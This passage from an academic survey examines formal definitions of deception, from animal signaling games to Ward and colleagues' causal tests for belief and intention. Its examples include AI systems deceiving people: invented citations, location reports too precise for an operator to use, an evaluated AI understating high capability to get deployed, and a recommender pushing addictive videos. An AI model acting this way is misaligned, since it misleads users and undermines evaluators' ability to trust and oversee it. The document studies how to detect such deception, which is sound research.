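A long survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, offers a formal version of the functional definition. It has six elements: a signaler, a receiver, a signal, an action, a benefit and time. At time *t* the signaler sends a signal Y*ₜ*. The receiver forms a belief X*ₜ* about the underlying state and then takes an action A*ₜ*. The signal is deceptive if

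1. A*ₜ* gives the signaler an actual or potential gain, whether immediate or delayed, direct or indirect,
2. A*ₜ* is rational given X*ₜ*, on some model of bounded rationality, and
3. X*ₜ* is out of line with what the signaler believes, even if it happens to be true.

For Searcy and Nowicki, X was a state of the world, such as the presence of a mate. Here X*ₜ* is something the receiver believes, so the definition again depends on the receiver's mind. The third condition makes it depend on the deceiver's mind again too, although Chen and colleagues say they are defining deception "regardless of mental-state analogues".

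Mary does not count as deceptive under the third condition, because John ends up believing what she believes. But Sartre's prisoner does, provided he gained something from the search, because he sent his interrogators to the cemetery where his comrade happened to be, and they came to believe something true that he did not believe. Chen and colleagues aren't consistent about this, since they also describe deception as inducing false beliefs. They define sustained deception as a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that increases the signaler's utility. Mary would again count as deceptive under that definition if her phone were always a day ahead.

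Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell deception from hallucination without asking about intentions. Suppose a model invents a citation and a user, impressed, rates the answer highly. The invention benefited the model, but this may be a coincidence. They would call it deception only if the model is more likely to invent citations when this benefits it, if it keeps doing so in similar contexts, and if experiments show that the citations change readers' beliefs and actions in ways that benefit the model.

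### Probabilities that move the wrong way

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defines deception in terms of probabilities, without relying on "belief" or "means". A signal carries information if receiving it changes the probabilities of states of the world. It carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Sending misinformation is deception if the sender does it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. The probabilities are those from the receiver's standpoint, but they needn't be degrees of belief, because Skyrms wants his theory to cover bacteria.

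In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of Skyrms's games with an imaginary species. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. A male can't see which type he has met. After the female calls to him, he chooses whether to mate on land, in the water or on the beach. The table gives the female's payoff first and the male's second.

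| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females give the same call, and aquatic females give a different one. We can name each call after the place the male goes when he hears it.

A male who hears the first call knows that the female is either terrestrial or amphibious, each with probability 1/2. Going to land or to the water would earn him 5 on average, while going to the beach guarantees him 8. He therefore goes to the beach, which makes this the beach call. If he hears the other call, he knows that she is aquatic, so he goes to the water and gets 10.

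When an amphibious female gives the beach call, it raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. She is not terrestrial, so the call carries misinformation. She gets a payoff of 10 and the male gets 8. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. On Skyrms's definition, she has deceived him.

Fallis and Lewis disagree. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you look under the third, which is empty. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the ball is under the second, Skyrms's measure counts what you saw as misinformation, even though it only ruled out a cup that was empty. The beach call changes the male's probabilities in exactly the same way. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and the beach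 call makes them more accurate.

Under this correction, a predatory firefly's mimicry may not count as deception. Suppose a male passes over 100 patches of grass, of which 80 are empty, 15 hold a *Photinus* female and 5 hold a *Photuris* female, and every female answers his flash. An answer raises the probability of a mate from 15% to 75% and of a predator from 5% to 25%. So when a predator answers, her flash makes the truth, that she is a predator, five times as probable. Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator's flash misled males when the mimicry was new, and that at equilibrium it is sneaky but not misleading or deceptive. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the correction, since the firefly was Skyrms's own example of deception.

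Their second objection concerns the benefit. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what she would have got if the receiver had known the truth. In another of their games, a sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would have got 0 if the receiver had known the truth. But she could have got 12 from a signal that gave the receiver no information. She benefits by Skyrms's standard, yet her interests don't explain why she sends the misleading signal, and natural selection would tend to make it rarer. She may mislead the receiver only by accident. They think the benefit belongs in the definition only because it is supposed to rule out such accidents.

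### Misleading as a function

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, rule out accidents directly. On their account, a state is deceptive if and only if

1. it has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of stopping someone from acquiring a piece of information, and
2. it does lead to a misinformative state.

Like Thormann, they determine a trait's function from its history or its maker's intention. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but they exist because they pump, so only pumping is their function. When a capuchin monkey mistakenly gives an alarm call, it misinforms the others, but monkeys have alarm calls because the calls were right often enough. Misinforming is therefore not the call's function, and the monkey hasn't deceived anyone.

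Artiga and Paternotte argue that deception need not involve a signal, benefit the deceiver or harm the deceived. They count a sea dragon that looks like seaweed as deceptive, though it isn't signaling to anyone. White lies help the person deceived, and in an experiment by Erat and Gneezy, some participants told lies that cost themselves a little and helped someone else more. Artiga and Paternotte found no comparable case in nature, so they imagine one. A monkey that can spot an elusive new predator warns its group with the call for a familiar one. The group escapes, though by a route better suited to the familiar predator, while the caller draws attention to itself. One could object that the call now means either predator, but they answer that the monkeys still flee as if from the familiar one.

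The philosopher Vladimir Krstić applies the functional account to people. He distinguishes the function of a behavior from its beneficial result. The function of the *Photuris* female's flash is to mislead males, and the result is that she gets food. A person may aim only at the result. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to enlarge their pupils because large pupils were considered beautiful. Pupils also widen when someone looks at a person they find attractive, and Krstić argues that the women looked more attractive because they seemed to be aroused. If so, the practice worked by misleading people, though the women didn't have to know this. Krstić calls such people deceptive but not deceitful, since a deceitful person intends to mislead. His verdict depends on why Venetians found large pupils beautiful, which is hard to check. If they simply liked big dark eyes, the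 belladonna didn't create a false impression.

On Krstić's notion of function, a behavior can get its function from training as well as from evolution. The robot hand therefore deceives and the model that repeats the myth about knuckles does not, which matches Dung's condition. Mary meets Dung's condition but does not deceive on the functional account, because she did not intend to mislead John and nothing selected her behavior for misleading people. The account thus reaches the usual judgment about her without mentioning what she believed, which Searcy and Nowicki's conditions could not do. To apply the account, however, researchers need to know the history of a behavior, and someone testing a finished model may have no record of why training favored one answer over another.

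### Fair codes that count as deceptive

Martínez's *Deception as cooperation* returns to Skyrms's game and treats the female and the male as partners who run a communication channel together. They want different things from it and need a code that serves both. If every female revealed her type, the average payoff would be 4.67 for females and 10 for males. Under the code with two calls, females average 10 and males 8.67. A fully cooperative team might settle halfway between these outcomes, at 7.33 for females and 9.33 for males.

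The following code achieves this. Terrestrial females give the beach call 70% of the time and a land call otherwise. Amphibious females give the beach call 30% of the time and the water call otherwise. Aquatic females always give the water call. A male who hears the beach call now assigns 70% to terrestrial and 30% to amphibious, and the beach is still his best choice.

If the caller is amphibious, her call has lowered the probability the male assigns to the truth from 33% to 30%. She gets 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Her call is therefore deceptive under Skyrms's conditions, even though the code was built to be fair. The stricter test of Fallis and Lewis doesn't exclude it, because this time the call makes the male's probabilities less accurate.

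Martínez thinks Skyrms's definition of deception, as a misleading signal that benefits its sender, captures much of what people mean by the word. But he objects to calling such signals manipulation, because one can't tell whether anyone is being exploited without looking at the whole code. He points to another equilibrium of the same game in which males always get 10 and females bear the whole loss from the compromise. If the sender is the manipulator in the two-call code, the receiver must be the manipulator in this one.

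However, selfish females would abandon the fair code, because an amphibious female gets 2 by giving the water call and could get 10 by giving the beach call. Martínez's point requires only that the code be possible. The point also depends on what we compare the male's payoff with. He does worse than if he had known everything, which is what Skyrms means by the receiver's expense. But without any signals he would always go to the water and average only 6.67, so the fair code leaves him no worse off than silence would.

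Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, cite Martínez but do not respond to him directly, though their replies to similar objections bear on his case. Critics had asked what they meant by a "misinformative state". If it was any state that raises the probability of something false, as Skyrms's measure suggests, then merely hiding the truth would count as deception. Monarch and viceroy butterflies, for example, look alike and both taste bad. A bird that sees a monarch has more reason than before to think it is seeing a viceroy, but the resemblance only hides which species it is. Artiga and Paternotte now define a misinformative state as one that represents the world falsely, so preventing a true representation is not enough.

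They also treat deception as a kind of mimicry. A deceptive trait is a partial copy of some model, and its function is to cause the same representation in the receiver that the model would cause, except that the representation is false. For example, a stick insect copies a branch, and a liar copies what an honest speaker would say, even if nobody has ever said that sentence.

On this account, the original beach call is not deceptive, because it conceals which of two types the female is without representing her as the wrong one. The fair code is harder to judge, because the table contains only payoffs and strategies, and the verdict depends on what the code is for. If a team designed it to divide the payoffs evenly, its calls don't have the function of causing false representations, and so aren't deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte think definitions built from such games go wrong because the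 players need no representations at all, which leaves only costs, benefits and probabilities to define deception with.

Their account must also explain why the predator's flash doesn't truthfully represent "mate or predator". On one theory they consider compatible with their view, an internal state represents whatever the mechanism producing it has the function of detecting. If the male's response to the flash evolved because it found him mates, then the state represents a mate, and it is false when a predator triggers it. Such a state requires no concepts and may fall well short of a belief, though it is unclear whether an eliminativist could accept it. Skyrms's definition requires less of a receiver and applies unchanged to bacteria, which send and receive signals. Artiga and Paternotte have to hold either that bacteria have some minimal form of cognition or that they only seem to deceive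 one another.

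## Testing for belief in a causal game

Ward and colleagues start from a signaling game, as Skyrms does, but they draw it as a causal graph. They use the graph to ask what a player would have done if it had seen something different, and they use the answer to decide what the player believes.

### The war game

In one example, a garrison (the signaler, S) is in a fort and an army (the target, T) is outside. The garrison is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the garrison knows which. The garrison either defends the fort or retreats. The army observes this choice, then either attacks or holds off.

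The army gets 1 if it attacks a weak garrison or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The garrison gets 2 if the army does not attack. It gets another 1 for doing what its type prefers: defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak.

Ward and colleagues model the war game as a structural causal game, a framework from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). Such a game is a graph with three kinds of variables. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables represent the agents' choices, and utility variables represent their payoffs. The war game has five variables.

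| Variable | Kind | Values | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of S | chance | strong, weak | nothing |
| Decision of S | decision | defend, retreat | type of S |
| Decision of T | decision | attack, hold off | decision of S |
| Payoff of S | utility | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | type of S, both decisions |
| Payoff of T | utility | 0 or 1 | type of S, decision of T |

An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before choosing. All other arrows represent causal effects. The army doesn't know the garrison's type, so no arrow runs from the type to the army's decision.

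Hammond and colleagues built the framework from two older ones. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had drawn games as graphs, called multi-agent influence diagrams, mainly to solve them efficiently. Judea Pearl had sorted causal questions into three levels: what we can infer about one variable from another, what happens if someone changes a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if a variable had been different. Questions at the third level need the most detailed model, in which every variable that nobody chooses is fully determined by its causes and its own random input. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, call one assignment of these random inputs a setting. Given a setting and everyone's policy, we can work out the value of every variable, then do so again with one thing changed. The war game has two settings to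 consider, one with a strong garrison and one with a weak one.

Ward and colleagues study a Nash equilibrium of this game, a pair of policies where neither player would gain by changing only its own policy. The garrison always defends, and the army attacks if and only if the garrison retreats. A weak garrison bluffs because it values avoiding an attack more than retreating. The army sees a defended fort whether the garrison is strong or weak, so holding off earns it 0.9 on average, while attacking would earn it 0.1.

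### What counts as an agent

When we ask what the army would do in an altered game, we have to assume that it would adapt to the change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it goes left, 30% of the time. If the odds change so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two percentages swap, and the mouse starts going left once it has learned this from repeated trials. By contrast, a rock that fits a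 pipe blocks the water well, but it would not grow if someone widened the pipe, so it is not an agent.

The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is. If the mouse could no longer affect anything, it would also stop adapting to where the cheese is. So the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

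A thermostat on its own is not an agent by this definition, though it qualified as having Thormann's generalized beliefs. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes.

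Sahbane and colleagues adopt this notion of agency because their tests for belief and intention depend on how an agent would adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that agents can take into account when they choose their policies from changes that come too late for that. A test that gives the army new information has to make the first kind of change, since an army that cannot revise its policy cannot use the information. If only the training process can revise a system's policy, then strictly the belief belongs to the system and its training together. This is less of a problem for a system that can adjust to what people tell it during a conversation.

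### The two-part test

According to Sahbane and colleagues, an agent believes φ if

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

This version improves on the original by Ward and colleagues by replacing "know", which refers to a state of mind, with "observe", which only requires an arrow into a decision. A proposition here is a statement about the values of variables, such as "the garrison is strong". To test whether an agent believes it, we add an arrow from the proposition to the agent's decision, let the agent choose its policy in this new game, and compare its choices there with what it actually did.

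Suppose the garrison is weak and defends, and the army holds off. Let φ be "the garrison is strong". If the army could observe whether φ was true, it would hold off when φ was true and attack when φ was false. It does hold off, so it meets both conditions for believing φ. Since φ is false, the army has a false belief about the garrison.

| | What it did | If it had observed "strong" | If it had observed "weak" | Believes the garrison is strong? |
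|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | hold off | hold off | attack | yes |
| Garrison | defend | defend | defend | no |

Without the second condition, a boulder outside the fort would also count as believing that the garrison was strong, since it never attacks either. The second condition requires behavior to depend on whether φ is true, which makes it possible to infer a belief from behavior.

The test also gives the right answer for the mistaken tennis umpire. He would have called the ball out if he had observed that it was out, so he believes his call.

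### A false belief that no signal created

Ward and colleagues do not raise the difficulties that follow, which come from working through the probabilities in their game and in related ones.

Before the garrison acts, the army assigns a probability of 0.9 to its being strong. Both types defend, so seeing the fort defended leaves that probability at 0.9. On Skyrms's measure, the signal carries no information, and therefore no misinformation. The army would hold off even if it couldn't see the fort. By defending, the weak garrison hides its weakness, which retreating would have revealed, but it doesn't cause the army to believe anything false.

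A second equilibrium of the same game shows this more clearly. Both types retreat, and the army attacks only a garrison that defends. A strong garrison retreats to avoid an attack, so the army again learns nothing and holds off. A weak garrison retreats because it prefers to, yet by the test the army still falsely believes that it is strong. The weak garrison only has to act like every other garrison for the army to have this false belief, even if the action doesn't suggest strength.

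The bluff fits Carson's broader definition, which includes keeping people in false beliefs, better than it fits the standard one.

The earlier paper *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) accepted signals without information as a possible means of deception. It compared what the target does with what it would do if it observed the truth, and did not test for belief. In one example, an AI is rewarded for accurately predicting whether a diamond is still in a vault, so it gives the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand. The human started at 50% and "cannot update their prior", so either guess is equally likely to be right. The paper concludes that the AI has an incentive to deceive the human, as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. The later belief test would count this human's guess as a belief, because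 someone who guesses that the diamond is there acts as though they had observed it there, and would have answered differently if they had observed that it was gone.

Sahbane and colleagues describe another game, in which the signal does cause a false belief. A number is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The signaler sees it and reports a number, and the target bets on the true number after seeing only the report. The signaler usually gains when the target bets correctly, but in a random tenth of cases it gains more if the target bets one number too high (with 0 following 2). It therefore reports the truth nine times in ten and the next number otherwise. Suppose the number is 1 and the signaler reports 2. The target's probability for 2 rises from 1/3 to 0.9, and its probability for 1 falls from 1/3 to 0.1. The target bets on 2 and, by the test, has a false belief. By the same test, the army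 outside the fort also has a false belief, even though its probabilities never changed.

### Acting as though certain

An agent can pass the test even if it thinks φ is probably false. Hammond and colleagues introduce their framework with a job-market game. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm uses an automated hiring system whose only input is whether the worker went. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

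Hammond and colleagues don't specify what share of workers are hard-working, so suppose it is 40%. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only people who went. Hiring a graduate earns the firm 0 on average (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2) and rejecting one loses it 0.4, so it hires them all. If it could observe which graduates were lazy, it would reject them. The firm therefore meets both of the test's conditions for believing that every graduate is hard-working, though it gives each of them a 60% chance of being lazy.

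It seems more natural to say that this firm took a reasonable gamble and lost than that a lazy graduate gave it a false belief. Ward and colleagues could answer that they are testing for acceptance, and that the lawyer in court also accepts a premise she doubts. That is a fair defense, but the standard definition of deception requires a false belief, and if every lost gamble counts as a false belief, the requirement excludes much less than it seems to.

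Ward and colleagues concede that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale. The army holds off whether it assigns a 51% or a 99% probability to a strong garrison, so it counts as having the same belief in both cases. At 49% it would attack. A continuous measure could show that the target in the number game lost most of its confidence in the truth and that the army lost none.

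The result also depends on the agent's other options. Suppose the army can also fall back to higher ground, which earns it 0.95 whatever the garrison's type. Holding off still earns 0.9 on average, so the army falls back. If it had observed that the garrison was strong, it would have held off and earned 1. It is therefore no longer acting as though it had observed this, so by the test it no longer believes the garrison is strong, even though its evidence has not changed. Acceptance may vary with context in this way, but a belief about the garrison should not depend on whether the army can fall back.

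### Seeing without believing

The garrison observes its own type directly, but it fails the second condition because it would defend whatever it observed. By the test, it therefore has no belief about its type. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that a weak garrison does not believe it is weak, whereas their definition of deception requires that it not believe it is strong. Both statements are true by the test, but it is also true by the test that a strong garrison does not believe it is strong.

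Ward and colleagues need only the conclusion that a bluffing garrison doesn't believe it is strong, which is surely right. But the reasoning behind it is suspect. Imagine a weak garrison that has miscounted its soldiers and defends because it sincerely thinks it is strong. If it had counted correctly, it would have defended anyway, as a bluff. By the test, this garrison has no belief about its strength either, so the test can't distinguish its honest mistake from a bluff. The test could identify the umpire's honest mistake because his call depends on what he sees.

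The liar in the number game does have a belief, because its lies depend on the truth. When it sees 1, it reports 2. It would have reported something else if it had seen any other number, so by the test it correctly believes that the number is 1. It isn't acting as though it had seen 2, because it would then have reported 0.

Ward and colleagues warn that behavior may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs, and the two weak garrisons are an example. A broader experiment would help distinguish them, however. If both garrisons knew that the army could never attack, the bluffer would retreat and the one that had miscounted would keep defending. The belief test doesn't detect this difference because it varies only what an agent observes about φ, not the agent's incentives.

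*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's beliefs without testing for them. The paper studies how to train an AI to report honestly on things its developers cannot observe. In its main example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The paper gives the AI its own causal model, separate from the true model of the environment. An honest answer is the one most probable according to the AI's model, given what it has observed. The paper also assumes that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

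With this approach, a garrison that observes its weakness believes it is weak, even if it always defends. The hiring system would be honest if it said a graduate was probably lazy. The army would still be wrong about the weak garrison, because "strong" remains its best guess. These answers are closer to what people ordinarily mean by belief. But someone has to find out what the agent's own model contains, and the functional test was attractive because it didn't require this. Friedl and colleagues point out that the beliefs of an uninterpretable system may be hidden from its developers.

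### Beliefs that change no choice

Suppose the army has orders not to attack, whatever it learns, and a spy fully convinces its commander that a weak garrison is strong. Under the test, the commander has no belief about the garrison's strength, because he would have held off anyway. Likewise, if a chatbot persuades a reader that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, but nothing she will ever do depends on it, she has no such belief under the test. Much of what people learn doesn't affect any foreseeable decision, so a test of this kind could miss a large share of the false beliefs that an AI system causes.

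Researchers can reduce the problem by adding decisions to the graph. For example, the commander might have to report the garrison's strength or decide whether to take a bet, and his belief would then affect what he does. But what he counts as believing depends partly on which of his decisions the researchers model. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition of an agent similarly depends on what the researcher includes in the graph. If a researcher leaves out the cheese, the mouse will seem to want its position for its own sake.

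### Players who disagree about the game

The army does not know the garrison's type, but it knows the odds of each type, the payoffs and what the garrison can see. The garrison knows that the army knows all this, and so on. Real agents may disagree even about what game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the diagrams to such cases, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

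In their example, an AI system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI reports its capability level, and a human who is testing for honesty and can see the true level then decides whether to deploy it. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The AI gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she does not, so it should tell the truth.

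The AI, however, thinks that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities. In the game it imagines, she sees only its report, and she gets 1 for deploying a system with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability. In that game, it makes sense for the AI to always report low capability. The human would still deploy it, because that would earn her 0.4 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5). In the real game, an AI with high capability that reports low gets caught, and the human does not deploy it.

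To represent this, Foxabbott and colleagues use a set of subjective models. Each consists of a game and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the models in the set. Two models are enough here. In the first, which contains the real game, the human is certain of the first model and the AI is certain of the second. In the second, which contains the imagined game, both are certain of the second. Because the models refer to each other and to themselves, they also determine what each agent believes about the other's beliefs, at every level. For example, the human knows that the AI thinks that she thinks she is testing for capability.

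Game theorists usually assume that players start from the same probabilities and that their beliefs differ only because they have different information. This cannot be true here, because the shared probabilities would have to give the real game a probability of zero. Without the assumption, a Nash equilibrium can include a random plan for what the human would do in the imagined game, although the AI has no reason to expect one from a rational human. The human is certain that she isn't in that game, so any plan for it is optimal given her beliefs.

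Foxabbott and colleagues propose limiting the depth of nested beliefs and working upward from the deepest level, choosing at each step the agent's best action given its own beliefs. They suppose that the AI thinks the human expects it to report truthfully. In the game the AI imagines, the human's best response to truthful reports is to deploy the AI if and only if it reports low capability. The AI's best response to that is always to report low capability. The real human anticipates this, checks the AI's true capability, and deploys it only if the report was honest.

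Friedl and colleagues name this framework as a way to extend their own work, in which the developers and the AI must share the same list of variables. But the framework provides no way to find out what an agent believes. The functional test was meant to infer beliefs from behavior, whereas here the modeler specifies the beliefs as probabilities and derives the behavior from them.

We can apply the functional test to this example by adding a chance variable for the kind of evaluation. Let φ be "this is a test of capability", which is false. When the AI's capability is high, it reports low, as it would if it had observed that φ was true. If it had observed that φ was false, it would have reported high. So it believes φ. When its capability is low, it would report low in either kind of evaluation, so under the test it has no belief about which kind it is in. The AI misunderstands its situation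 in the same way in both cases, but the test detects this only when the AI has high capability to hide, which is one case in ten.

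## Testing for intention and assembling the definition

On the standard definition, causing a false belief is deception only if the deceiver intends to cause it, so Ward and colleagues need a test for intention as well as one for belief. For both, they ask what an agent would do in an altered game. Suppose Bob burns down his garage, worth 60 to him, to collect an insurance payout worth 100, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would do better to leave the garage standing, but if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to burn the garage. Bob therefore intends to get the payout but not to destroy the car.

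Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, introduce their test with this example, without the numbers. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Under this test, agents intend means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Side effects are not intended, even if the agent foresees them. Some legal definitions treat near-certain side effects as indirectly intended, such as the deaths of the people on board when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it.

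### Intending the best possible outcome

The test goes back to *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), in which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted to make judgments of moral responsibility precise enough for machines. They say an agent intends to affect certain variables if it would have no reason to prefer its action once those variables already had the values the action would give them. By this condition, a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. But the surgeon does not intend the patient's death, even though it is a possible outcome. They therefore add a second condition, that among the values the agent considers possible, it intends the one with the highest expected utility.

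People often act for several reasons at once, which complicates the test for intention. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he gains 50 from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so under a simple version of the test, he would intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of variables that would together remove his reason to act. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

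The other complication is that what someone intends depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job at all. Compared with no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeler choose a "reference set" of alternatives, and suggest including the default action and sometimes the one that society considers moral.

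### The sleeping user

Ward and colleagues (2024) keep most of this but find two faults in the rule about the best possible outcome. Their example is a video recommender whose user is equally likely to be in the mood for comedy or drama. The recommender is told the user's mood and can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. It is rewarded when the user watches, which happens if the video is addictive or matches the mood. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the recommender gets a high reward whatever it showed.

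Suppose the user falls asleep one evening in ten, a sleeping user is worth 8 to the recommender, and one who stays awake and watches is worth 1. A recommender that always shows addictive videos earns 1.7 on average (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1). One that always picks the wrong genre earns 0.8 on average, all of it from sleeping users. By the first step, the recommender intends to affect watch time. Watch time takes its best value when the user is asleep, so by the second step the recommender intends that value.

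The test is wrong in both cases. It implies that the recommender intends users to fall asleep, which the recommender cannot cause. Because a better outcome was possible, the test also implies that the recommender does not intend to get waking users to watch, even though it chose addictive videos for that purpose.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner were already uneasy about cases like the second. They thought it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket *intends* to win the top prize, and suggested saying "hopes" instead when an action's result is uncertain. They also considered counting all reasonably good outcomes as intended, rather than only the best. With that change, the definition would attribute to the recommender the intention it obviously has, but would still count it as intending that its users fall asleep.

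### The subjective test

The repair is to ask about intention separately for each setting of the random inputs. Let *π* be the policy the agent follows and *π′* an alternative from the reference set. Let *Y* be a set of variables, and for each of them let *W* be a set of settings. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting if *Y* and *W* can include that outcome and that setting while satisfying

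E(*U* | *π*) ≤ E(*U* | *π′*, with *Y* fixed in *W*)

and if no smaller *Y* or *W* would satisfy it.

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the chosen settings, the variables in *Y* still took the values that *π* would have given them. When the right side is at least as large, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer *π*. Requiring that nothing smaller would suffice excludes side effects and lucky accidents.

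The test compares the recommender's policy of showing addictive videos with a policy of always picking the wrong genre. If waking users were guaranteed to watch, the wrong genre would also earn 1.7, so the recommender intends waking users to watch. Guaranteeing that sleeping users leave the app running would add nothing, because they do so under either policy. The test therefore excludes the settings in which users are asleep, so the recommender does not intend anyone to fall asleep. Ward and colleagues prove in general that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can influence.

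The choice of alternative still matters a lot. A policy of showing each user what they are in the mood for would also earn 1.7. If this helpful policy is the only alternative, the addictive policy earns no more, so under the test the recommender intends nothing by choosing the addictive one. Yet someone worried about manipulation would probably make this comparison.

Ward and colleagues call this test subjective because the game represents the world as the agent believes it to be. They borrow an example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but in his model of the situation the pedestrian was someone else, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running the man over.

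### The behavioral test

It is hard to tell what model of the world an AI system has, or whether it has one. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which replaces the comparison of expected utilities with a behavioral test. An observer fixes the outcome in the relevant settings and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. As before, the sets of variables and settings must be as small as possible. The observer needs a causal model of the environment and a record of how the agent adapts to changes in it, but does not need to know the agent's goals. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that always makes the best choice and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

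They apply this test to agents trained on *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, it kept running right. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for running, although it had collected the coin every time it succeeded in training. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so by the test it intended to get the coin. They also try the test on GPT-4, with less clear results.

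This use of the test is convincing because people who had watched only the standard game would have guessed wrong. The drawback is that many things adapt, and Ward and colleagues admit that a very broad range of systems could count as having intentions under the behavioral definition. They think the definition is more appropriate the better a system can be modeled as a rational agent.

A legal account of intent requires more than the behavioral test. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), Duff holds that someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could perhaps qualify, because training made it more likely to choose actions that had led to reward. But the paper's agents have no model of their environment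 to predict what an action will do, and the paper acknowledges that calling their training experience "belief" may stretch the term. The behavioral test avoids this question because it doesn't require belief.

### Three conditions

With tests for belief and intention, one can restate the standard definition for causal games. In the version by Ward and colleagues (2023), S deceives T about φ if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
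2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

In the war game, the garrison is strong nine times in ten. Sahbane and colleagues compare a policy of always defending with an honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. The garrison's payoff is 2 points if the army does not attack, plus 1 point if the garrison does what its type prefers.

| Garrison's policy | Army's policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Average |
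|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | attack if the garrison retreats | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | attack if the garrison retreats | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest | never attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending beats honesty by 0.1. If the army were never going to attack, honesty would be better than bluffing, because a weak garrison could retreat unharmed, as it prefers. The garrison therefore bluffs to keep the army from attacking, so condition 1 holds.

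The belief test already showed that the other two conditions hold, since the army falsely believes that a weak garrison is strong and the garrison does not believe this. All three conditions hold, so the weak garrison deceives the army.

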